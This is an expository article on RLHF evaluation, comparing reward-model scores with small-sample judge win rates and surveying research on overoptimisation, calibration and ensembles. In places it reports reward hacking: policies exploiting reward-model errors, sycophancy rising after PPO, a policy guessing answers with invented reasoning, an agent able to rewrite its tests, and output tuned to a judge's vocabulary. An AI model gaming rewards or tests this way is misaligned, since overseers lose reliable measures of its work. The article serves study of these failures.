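# Small-sample judge win rates as a check on reward-model scores during RLHF training

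## Reward scores, judges and win rates

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's preferences between answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers track that score during training, but a rising score does not guarantee better answers, so they commonly run another check. At intervals, they take a small set of prompts, from a few dozen to a thousand, and ask a judge, usually another language model, whether the trained model's answers beat a fixed set of rival answers. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's answer.

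RLHF, which became widely known through ChatGPT, is now one of several stages in what developers call post-training, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Models first imitate good example answers, and they also train on problems such as mathematics, where a program can verify the result. RLHF handles the rest, largely style and subtler preferences that are hard to write down as rules. These have no answer key, so checking the outcome takes a judge.

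### From preference pairs to a trained policy

RLHF starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Developers take many prompts and sample two or more answers to each, and human labellers (or, in some pipelines, another language model) pick the best. A prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer makes one preference pair. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, Lambert reports about 33,000 prompts at this stage, with four to nine answers ranked for each.

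The pairs train a reward model. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer on top, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

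Here r is the score, and σ turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the model strongly toward reversing the order.

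A reward model's predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The constant can also differ between prompts. A reward model could add five points to every answer about cooking and subtract five from every answer about tax law without changing the loss, because training teaches it which of two answers to the same prompt is better and never compares answers to different prompts.

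Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, a manual page for the company's open-source training library TRL, shows summaries of two Reddit posts with their reward scores. A summary of a post about an unwanted infatuation gets 3.92, and a summary of a post about taking revenge on a noisy mother gets 6.84. The second may be the better summary, but the scores don't establish that, because no preference pair compared the two.

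Once the reward model is in place, it can be used to train the language model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and a copy of it saved during the run is called a checkpoint. At each step the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the RLHF literature uses one of two algorithms for this training.

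Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network to predict, at each token (a word or piece of a word), how much reward the answer will earn. PPO then makes a token more likely if the outcome was better than predicted and less likely if it was worse. It stops changing a token's probability further once that probability has moved by more than a set proportion since the answer was sampled. Hugging Face's default is 20%.

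Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the extra network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and rates each one by how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's average. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, GRPO therefore uses only the score differences between answers to the same prompt.

### The reward score and the penalised reward

Neither algorithm normally chases the score without restraint. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

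maximise: average of r(prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer is under the policy than under the starting model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 10 nats means that a typical answer is about 22,000 times likelier under the policy, or about 5% likelier per token over an answer of 200 tokens. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat, so the policy stays close to the starting model when β is large and can move further to increase reward when β is small.

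The penalty is used despite this drawback because the reward model's scores are most trustworthy on answers like those it was trained on. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives the penalty two purposes, one of which is to keep the policy's output from straying drastically from what the reward model saw in training. When the penalty fails to do this, further training can raise the score while people come to like the answers less, which is known as overoptimisation.

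The penalty also makes charts easy to misread, because two different numbers are called reward. The *reward score* is the reward model's output, averaged over prompts. The *penalised reward* is that score minus the KL penalty. Hugging Face logs the first as "objective/scores" and the second as "objective/rlhf_reward", and tells users that the second should keep going up if training works as intended.

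The reward score and the penalised reward can move differently. With β = 0.05, the library's default, a checkpoint with a reward score of 3.0 and a divergence of 10 nats has a penalised reward of 2.5. A later checkpoint that scores 4.0 at a divergence of 30 nats has the same penalised reward, so the penalised curve looks flat while the unpenalised curve rises by a full point. Anyone comparing a reward curve with a win rate needs to know which of the two it plots. The unpenalised score is the relevant one for judging whether the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors.

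Algorithms apply the penalty in different places. PPO implementations for language models traditionally subtract it from the reward at each token and add the reward model's score only at the end of the answer. Standard GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, so its reward is the reward model's score alone. Lambert notes that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning tasks now turn the penalty off, which leaves only one number to plot.

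Even the plain score can include adjustments. Hugging Face recommends an option that subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any answer that doesn't end with an end-of-text marker. With that option on, part of an early rise in the average score may only reflect the policy learning to finish its answers.

### Judges, references and win rates

A judge is a person or model outside the training loop that picks the better of two answers to a prompt. Model judges follow written instructions. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a case study in summarising Reddit posts, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo which of two summaries better covered the most important points of a post without unimportant or irrelevant details. It randomised their order because a judge may favour whichever answer it reads first.

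"Outside the training loop" describes how a model is used, not its type. The same language model can judge a policy in one project and supply the preference labels for a reward model in another. If it does both in one project, the two models are still separate, but the reward model has learned to reproduce the judge's preference labels, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the reward scores are accurate.

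One of the two answers comes from the policy. The other comes from the reference, which is the fixed model or fixed set of answers that the policy has to beat. (RLHF code often uses "reference model" for the starting model in the KL penalty. The two can coincide: a tool in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* compares the policy with its own initial version, or with the trainer's reference model where one is available, and logs the result at each evaluation step.)

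The judged win rate, w, is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's answer, with a tie counting one half:

w = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of prompts

Suppose a judge compares answers to 100 prompts and returns 52 wins, 8 ties and 40 losses. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate is (52 + 4) / 100, or 56%. An even match would give 50%.

Win rates depend on how ties are counted, and the choice matters more when ties are common. Dropping the eight ties from the example gives 52 out of 92, or 56.5%, and counting them as losses gives 52%. With 30 wins, 50 ties and 20 losses, the win rate is 55% if each tie counts as half a win, 60% if ties are dropped, and 30% if they count as losses. Two published win rates may therefore be impossible to compare without knowing how each one treats ties.

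The choice of opponent matters at least as much. Hugging Face reports that a PPO checkpoint trained on the Reddit summaries had a "preferred rate" of 64.7%, against 33.0% for the model it started from, with GPT-4o mini as judge. Hugging Face does not name the opponent in the sentence that reports these figures. They add up to 97.7%, so they might be the two sides of one contest with a few ties, but they might equally come from two contests against a third set of summaries. In the second case, the gap is wider than it looks, because if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a checkpoint that wins 64.7% against a common opponent should win about 79% against one that wins 33.0%.

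Developers care about the true win rate, θ, which is the share of prompts on which the people whose preferences matter would prefer the policy's answer. Those people might be the product's users or experts in a field, and deciding who they are takes some thought. Nobody observes θ directly, so developers estimate it with a judged win rate, which relies on a limited number of prompts and a judge who is sometimes wrong.

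### Why the judge is usually a model

The average reward score takes almost no extra work to monitor, because the reward model already scores the answers that the policy writes in training. But training aims to raise this score, so a rise is weak evidence of anything else. Training does not use the judge's verdicts to update the policy, so it puts no direct pressure on the policy to write answers the judge prefers. Using a judge takes more work, because someone must generate fresh answers, pair them with the reference's and pay for each comparison.

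Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs around $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. Checking 20 checkpoints on 200 prompts each takes 4,000 comparisons, which would cost roughly $4,000 to $40,000 with human judges and less than $40 with a model. Human judges also take longer, so their results may arrive too late to stop a bad run.

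*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) argued for using GPT-4 in place of human judges, because human evaluation, though the gold standard, is "exceptionally slow and costly". To test this, six models answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. On the first part of the questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between two human labellers.

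Those percentages, which did a lot to make model judges respectable, exclude ties and inconsistent verdicts. When these are included, agreement drops to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people, where random voting would give 33%. Agreement also depended on how far apart the two models were, ranging from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A policy after a little RLHF may well be closely matched with the model it started from, so the lower figure is more relevant to a check during training. GPT-4 is now old and newer judges may do better, but a better model will not remove people's disagreement with one another. Lambert notes that AI feedback plays a far bigger part in evaluation than in training, but expects that it will never fully replace human data for either.

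*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new training algorithm with PPO. The two performed similarly on the paper's quantitative metrics. GPT-4o mini then compared their final answers, seeing each pair in both orders. It received 64 queries per setting and dataset, covering 32 pairs of answers. The new algorithm won more often at every strength of KL penalty tested, on both datasets. The paper suggests that the new algorithm may generalise better than PPO, but acknowledges that the confidence intervals are wide because there were few test cases.

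Before accepting that explanation, one would want to know whether the metrics and the win rate measure the same thing, since a score averaged over prompts and a count of wins can disagree even when nothing has gone wrong. One would also want to know whether a lead on 32 pairs of answers is larger than chance would produce and, if it is, whether GPT-4o mini correctly judged which answers were better.

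## Why a rising reward score can mean worse answers

The worrying reason for a reward score and a win rate to diverge is overoptimisation, in which the score rises while the answers get worse. This can happen even if nobody makes a mistake.

Earlier models, often including the one the policy starts from, wrote the answers in the preference pairs, so the reward model has learned which answers of that kind people prefer. After enough training steps, the policy writes answers that are longer or more confident than any in those pairs, or laid out differently. The reward model has to extrapolate to score these answers, and its errors tend to grow.

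The reward model's errors don't cancel out in an average over many prompts, because training favours the answers with the highest scores, and a high score can come from a good answer or from an error that inflates it. Suppose that a policy writes eight equally good answers to a prompt, and that the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be 1.4 points too high on average. With 100 answers, the excess is 2.5 points. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates what the item is worth.

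In a hypothetical example, answers in the comparison data are 50 to 300 words long and longer ones are better, so the reward model learns to give one point per 100 words. True quality matches this score up to 300 words, then falls by one point per 100 words. As the policy's answers grow from 200 to 500 words, the reward score rises from 2 to 5, while true quality rises from 2 to 3 and then falls to 1.

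### Measuring the decline

Researchers had often noticed this effect by 2022 but had seldom measured it carefully, because every point on the curve needs many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. Gao and colleagues held out 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the policy's gold score as optimisation proceeded.

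They optimized against the proxy score in two ways, with reinforcement learning (PPO) and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n draws n answers from the starting model, without further training, and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. A larger n selects more strongly for high proxy scores and increases the KL divergence from the starting model, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives about 6 nats, and the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

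With both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting model's gold score to zero, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold scores:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α controls the gain, and β controls how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.) The values differ between the two methods and between reward models.

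Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, which puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β times that distance. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

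With α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. Reaching that point takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The curve is fairly flat near the peak. The gold score is 1.2 at both 4 and 9 nats, so the proxy's gains between those two points bring no net improvement. The gold score returns to zero at 25 nats, but best-of-n would need roughly 200 billion samples per prompt to get there.

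Reinforcement learning can go that far. With the values α = 1 and β = 0.4 in its formula, which are also invented, the gold score peaks at 1.8, at about 20 nats. At twice the peak distance, the policy still has 61% of its best gain, whereas best-of-n at twice its own peak distance has lost all of its gain. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. They therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised.

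The researchers chose the formulas by trying different shapes on the data, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence for them. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because they settled on it when they had results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training, as the researchers acknowledge.

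Larger proxy reward models did better, and β fell smoothly as they grew. More comparison data also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better position, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

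These are averages over many prompts, and the scores for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 is an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rises again to 0.55.

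The gold model thus scores the pothole above the sponge, although the sponge is the riddle's usual answer. The setup's main weakness is that it treats the gold model's score as true quality, so it cannot show a policy exploiting errors that the gold model and the proxy share. Gao and colleagues also note that the setup leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

Declines also appear in experiments that don't need a gold model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had reward models choose among up to 32 solutions to programming problems and used software tests to check which were correct. With many of the reward models, the chosen solutions eventually got worse as the number of candidates grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in accuracy for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics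 problems.

### Why noise alone cannot cause a decline

Selecting overrated answers sounds like enough to explain the fall, but it isn't. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score X plus an error Z, where X and Z are independent and both normally distributed. The expected true score of an answer whose proxy score is x̂ is then

E[X | x̂] = E[X] + k(x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]), where k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

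This is an ordinary regression line whose slope is the covariance of the true and proxy scores divided by the variance of the proxy score. Because the error is independent of the true score, that covariance equals Var(X).

If the error has half the variance of the true score, k is two thirds, and raising the proxy score by three points raises the expected true score by two. If the error has four times the variance of the true score, k is only 0.2. The expected true score then rises much less than the proxy score, but k is never negative, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score. Gao and colleagues call this shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They associate it mainly with α in their formulas.

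A decline requires a different kind of error. One candidate is independent error with a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. An extremely high proxy score then usually comes from one enormous error on an ordinary answer, whereas with normal errors it usually takes both a good answer and a large positive error. As selection gets stronger, the expected true score can therefore rise at first and then fall back toward that of an average answer.

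Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, in RLHF with a KL penalty, heavy-tailed reward error allows some policies to reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. If the error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which counts against heavy-tailed error as the explanation for ordinary learned reward models, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

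The other possible cause is error that grows as the policy's answers become less like those in the comparison data, as in the example of answer length. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and expect that it causes most of the decline in their experiments, and most of the β term. It can also do more damage than independent heavy-tailed noise, because the reward model may keep rewarding a feature that makes answers worse. True quality can then fall below its starting level.

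The mathematics results in *From Curiosity to Caution* fit the explanation that the reward model goes wrong on unfamiliar answers. When the selection rule penalised those answers, accuracy kept improving as the number of samples grew. These results come from one benchmark.

### What a KL penalty and an ensemble can do

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty helped only in the way that stopping training sooner would have. Penalised and unpenalised runs had the same gold score at the same KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy had moved, but the penalised runs settled at a smaller divergence. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, widening the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training.

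Someone still has to choose how strong to make the penalty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran a similar experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a penalty coefficient of 0.2, which made the policy significantly worse.

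They instead trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The policy's reward was either the lowest of the five scores, or their average minus an amount that grew with how much the scores differed. Both rules make it harder for the policy to exploit one model's mistake. With best-of-n, neither rule showed any overoptimisation up to 12,500 samples per prompt, whereas a plain average of the five scores did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, both rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance.

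In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models five times. The pretrained models differed only in their random seed. The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretrained models scored the same 16 answers, their highest-scoring answers differed more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant replies. Disagreement also grew as RLHF proceeded. Ensembles helped, especially when their members came from different pretrained models.

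An ensemble of reward models doesn't protect against errors that all its members make. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy, summaries became too short, and when they trained for quality, summaries became too wordy. Assistant replies became formulaic in layout.

The two papers may disagree less than they seem to. Coste and colleagues used a gold model both to label the comparisons and to measure the results, so a bias in those labels could never count as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from human annotators, and five reward models trained on the same data can all learn the same misleading pattern. Their setup is closer to that of a developer running RLHF on real preference data.

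Later work has reduced the computation ensembles require without removing this difficulty. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that share most of their parameters or average the parameters of several reward models into one. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a KL penalty and an ensemble on Llama-3.1-8B, measuring sycophancy as how often the model abandoned correct answers when the user disagreed. The rate was 34.1% before RLHF and 67.6% after ordinary PPO. The KL penalty lowered it to 53.8% and the ensemble to 49.8%, so more than half of the increase remained with the penalty and nearly half with the ensemble.

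### Other shapes of the curve

A flawed reward model doesn't always produce a rise followed by a fall in answer quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. If a reward model adds the same constant to the true score of every answer, all its scores are wrong, but it still ranks answers perfectly, so selecting answers by score does no harm. Whether selection does harm depends on whether the errors favour bad answers over good ones.

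Answer quality can also decline before the policy has moved far. Wahi points out that a serious error in the reward model can lie close to the starting model, in which case a small change in the policy is enough to exploit it. A low KL divergence therefore does not guarantee that a checkpoint is sound.

For best-of-n and some related methods, Khalaf and colleagues identify four possible curves for true quality. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They call the rise and fall "inevitable" in their abstract, but by their own account it depends on how true quality varies with the reward score.

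They also present a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets harder, whatever the true reward. That seems too general. For example, the starting model's good answers might be those with reward scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. A random answer would then be good 40% of the time, the highest-scoring of two 56% of the time, the highest-scoring of 20 only 12% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100,000 almost always. Quality rises, falls and rises again, so it changes direction twice. The claim does hold if average true quality, plotted against the reward score, changes direction no more than once. So a fall in quality doesn't prove that every later checkpoint will be worse, although it would be unwise to count on a recovery.

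### Why reward-model accuracy doesn't settle the matter

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of preference pairs and count how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. If independent normal noise were the only problem, this accuracy would be enough to predict how much true quality rises with the reward score. For two random answers to a prompt, an accuracy of *a* would mean a gain of k = sin²(π(a − ½)) points of true quality per point of reward score, which is half a point at 75% accuracy.

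A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs counts every mistake equally, whatever its size, and covers only the answers in that set. Suppose the model adds ten points whenever an answer opens with a particular compliment. If no answer in the test set opens that way, the error doesn't affect its accuracy. But a policy that happens to produce the compliment during training will soon use it in all its answers.

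Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models, reversing a different share of the training labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For every pairing, they compared the gain from optimising against the proxy with the gain from optimising against the gold model. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies of similar accuracy could behave differently. With one gold model there was almost no decline in the gold score, while with another nearly every proxy led to one.

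Frick and colleagues ran the same kind of test with people. They used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B and collected 12,190 votes from users who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. Five of the trained models scored above the original and four scored slightly below it, by margins too small to distinguish from no change. Training with one developer's 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a clearly better model than training with its 20-billion-parameter one.

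Among these nine, scores on RewardBench, then the standard test for reward models, correlated negatively with the users' preferences. Accuracy on a large and varied set of human preferences had a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on the categories of prompt where each reward model was weakest predicted the users' preferences slightly better, which makes sense if training exploits weaknesses.

Accuracy on the right data is informative, but Frick and colleagues got the 0.77 correlation using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The original model wrote all those answers in advance, which made the task fairly easy for the reward models because they never had to score the output of a policy that was moving away from the original model. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may cause more overoptimisation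 and require different qualities in a reward model. The weaker correlation that Wen and colleagues found for PPO is consistent with this warning.

### Newer training methods

Gao and colleagues' formulas describe PPO and best-of-n on models from the GPT-3 family, and there is no reason to expect their coefficients to hold for other methods. The underlying problem still occurs with methods such as GRPO, which rates each answer against others to the same prompt. GRPO changes how scores turn into updates but not the scores themselves, so if a learned reward model overrates an answer, GRPO makes that answer more likely.

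Changing the source of the reward replaces some errors with others. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model trained on another model's preferences inherits that model's blind spots. Programs that check answers to mathematics or coding problems avoid errors of subjective judgment, but they typically check only the final result. A policy can earn full reward by guessing correctly and inventing the reasoning, and an agent with access to the tests may be able to rewrite them.

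Gao and colleagues did not account for deliberate manipulation of the reward model because they thought the models of 2022 were too weak for it. They warned that their trends might break down once models became capable of it. But a policy can mislead a more modern evaluator without deliberate manipulation. Wahi describes a production system in which developers optimised a model's written instructions, not its parameters, and a language-model judge scored the results. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change.

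## Why an average score and a win rate can disagree without any exploitation

The average reward score can rise while the win rate stays flat, even when the policy has exploited nothing and the reward model and the judge agree on every pair of answers. This can happen because the win rate counts only which answer is better on each prompt, while the average score also depends on how much better it is.

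### A ten-prompt example

Suppose a reward model scores the policy's answer and the reference's answer to each of ten prompts. On two prompts the policy's answer scores 8 points higher, and on the other eight it scores 0.5 points lower. The mean gap is

(2 × 8 − 8 × 0.5) / 10 = +1.2

so a chart of average scores puts the policy ahead. But the reward model itself ranks the policy's answer higher on only two of the ten prompts, which is a win rate of 20%.

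That 20% treats every gap of −0.5 as a certain loss. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that trails by 0.5 still has a 38% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 8 has a 99.97% chance. The average of these probabilities is the win rate that the reward model predicts:

(2 × 0.9997 + 8 × 0.378) / 10 = 0.50

σ has to be applied to each gap before averaging, because it flattens out for large gaps. Applying it to the mean gap instead incorrectly gives σ(1.2), or 77%. One gap of +8 offsets sixteen gaps of −0.5 in the mean, but only about four in the predicted win rate.

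A policy can also win most comparisons while its average score falls. If it gains 0.5 points on each of eight prompts and loses 8 points on each of the other two, its mean gap is −1.2 and its win rate is 80%. A developer who watched only the win rate would miss two very bad answers.

Neither the win rate nor the mean score gap is the single correct summary. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) set two conditions for evaluating a model on preference data: a more preferred answer must get a higher value, and prompts and answers must count in proportion to how often they occur. They prove that any measure meeting both conditions is an average of some increasing function of the preference probability p. The ordinary win rate averages p itself. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the mean gap averages the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which grow without limit as p approaches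 1.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) compares an answer that beats a reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. The second answer scores 2.3 points higher, and the same 2.3 points would raise a 50% win rate to 91%. If the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the two answers, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell them apart.

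Ordinary RLHF rewards those 2.3 points in full. Wang and colleagues compared policies trained on raw scores with policies trained on a transformed reward, which levels off once an answer is clearly better than a good reference answer. At about the same KL divergence, the policies trained on raw scores had more answers with very high scores and more with very low ones, so lopsided gains like those in the ten-prompt example may be common. The transformed reward also produced higher win rates over the starting model, but it reduced exploitation too, such as formatting answers as lists to get higher scores, so the improvement doesn't show how much averaging matters on its own.

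Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, report that maximising reward can fail to maximise the chance of winning, even when the Bradley-Terry model describes preferences perfectly. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the same model one policy is best on both average score and win rate. Both results can be right despite the apparent conflict. A policy that always gave the highest-scoring possible answer would rank first on both measures, but real checkpoints fall short of that, and the measures can rank two of them differently.

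### What a point of reward is worth

Comparing the scores of answers to the same prompt removes their arbitrary constant, but their scale is still arbitrary. The table shows the ten-prompt example for three reward models that rank every pair identically: the original, one with scores half as large, and one with scores twice as large.

| Gaps (two prompts, eight prompts) | Mean gap | Reward model's win rate | Predicted win rate | σ(mean gap) |
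|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4, −0.25 | +0.6 | 20% | 55% | 65% |
| +8, −0.5 | +1.2 | 20% | 50% | 77% |
| +16, −1 | +2.4 | 20% | 42% | 92% |

All three have the same accuracy on any set of preference pairs, so we cannot use accuracy to tell which scale is right. The scale is right only if the reward model is calibrated. For example, when the model gives an answer a 70% chance of being preferred, people should prefer it about 70% of the time.

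The Bradley-Terry loss encourages calibration in principle because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but developers still have to test for it. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual measure, expected calibration error. This measure groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between each bin's average predicted probability and its actual share of preferences, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

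*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) applied this measure to reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints, perhaps because a small slip can ruin an otherwise good answer to such prompts.

A developer can't predict a win rate from a score gain if the reward model is poorly calibrated. If people prefer the two high-scoring answers in the example only 80% of the time, the expected win rate drops from 50% to 46%. If the eight small deficits are noise and those answers are really as good as the reference's, the expected win rate is 60%. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that leading reward models are oversensitive, giving different scores to answers of equal quality, so the second case is realistic. A developer can allow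 for this by counting small gaps as ties, which would also raise the win rate computed from the reward model's scores from 20% to 60%.

Even if the reward model were well calibrated, a large gap between two answers' scores would not necessarily mean that one was much better. Labellers usually record which answer they prefer, but not by how much. If everyone prefers a summary without a typo to the same summary with one, the score gap should be large even though the typo matters little.

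The problem gets worse when labellers want different things. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues about preferences that depend on information missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is. In that case, Bradley-Terry training on uniformly drawn pairs ranks answers by their average chance of winning rather than their average benefit. Suppose 60% of users find answer A slightly better and 40% find answer B far better. A gets the higher score even if B does more good overall.

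### Three numbers on the same pairs

A developer can find out whether averaging explains a disagreement by computing three numbers on the same pairs of answers:

- the mean gap, which is the average of the policy's score minus the reference's score
- the reward model's win rate, which is the share of pairs where that gap is positive, with ties counting half
- the judge's win rate

The mean gap and the reward model's win rate come from the same scores. If the mean gap rises between two checkpoints while the reward model's win rate doesn't, averaging must be the cause, and a histogram of the gaps will show which prompts are responsible. If the judge's win rate differs from the reward model's, the two disagree about which answers are better.

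Suppose the mean gap rises from 0.4 to 1.2. If the reward model's win rate goes from 58% to 57% and the judge's from 56% to 55%, the policy has made large gains on a few prompts. If the reward model's win rate instead rises to 74% while the judge's falls to 49%, overoptimisation is a possible explanation. Large gains on a few prompts and overoptimisation can also occur in the same run.

The training reward curve can't replace the mean gap, because it usually covers different prompts and leaves out the reference's scores. The curve can move when the mix of prompts changes, even if the policy stays the same.

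Small gaps complicate the comparison between the two win rates. In the ten-prompt example, the reward model's win rate is 20%, but its probabilities predict that people would split evenly. A judge's win rate of 50% would therefore match the reward model's prediction, even though it would look like a serious disagreement. When many gaps are close to zero and the reward model is reasonably calibrated, the predicted win rate is worth computing as well.

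Matching win rates can also hide disagreement. Suppose that, out of ten prompts, the reward model prefers the policy's answers only on prompts 1 and 2, and the judge prefers them only on prompts 9 and 10. Both win rates are 20%, but the reward model and the judge agree on only six prompts. Counting agreements pair by pair shows this and requires no extra judgments.

Two sets of scores can correlate across many prompts but agree less about which answer to a given prompt is better. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge that scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help anyone choose between two answers to the same prompt.

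### Saturation against a weak reference

The judge's win rate also depends on the opponent. Suppose the policy leads the reference by the same number of points on every prompt and the Bradley-Terry model holds. Increasing the lead from zero to one point raises the win rate from 50% to 73%, or 46 extra wins on 200 prompts. Increasing it from three points to four raises the win rate from 95% to 98%, or about 6 extra wins. A decline from four points to three is equally hard to detect, so a weak reference can hide the start of overoptimisation. Random variation in the win rate also shrinks near 100%, but more slowly than the effect of a one-point change, so detecting the same small change in the lead takes about five times as many prompts at 95% as at 50%.

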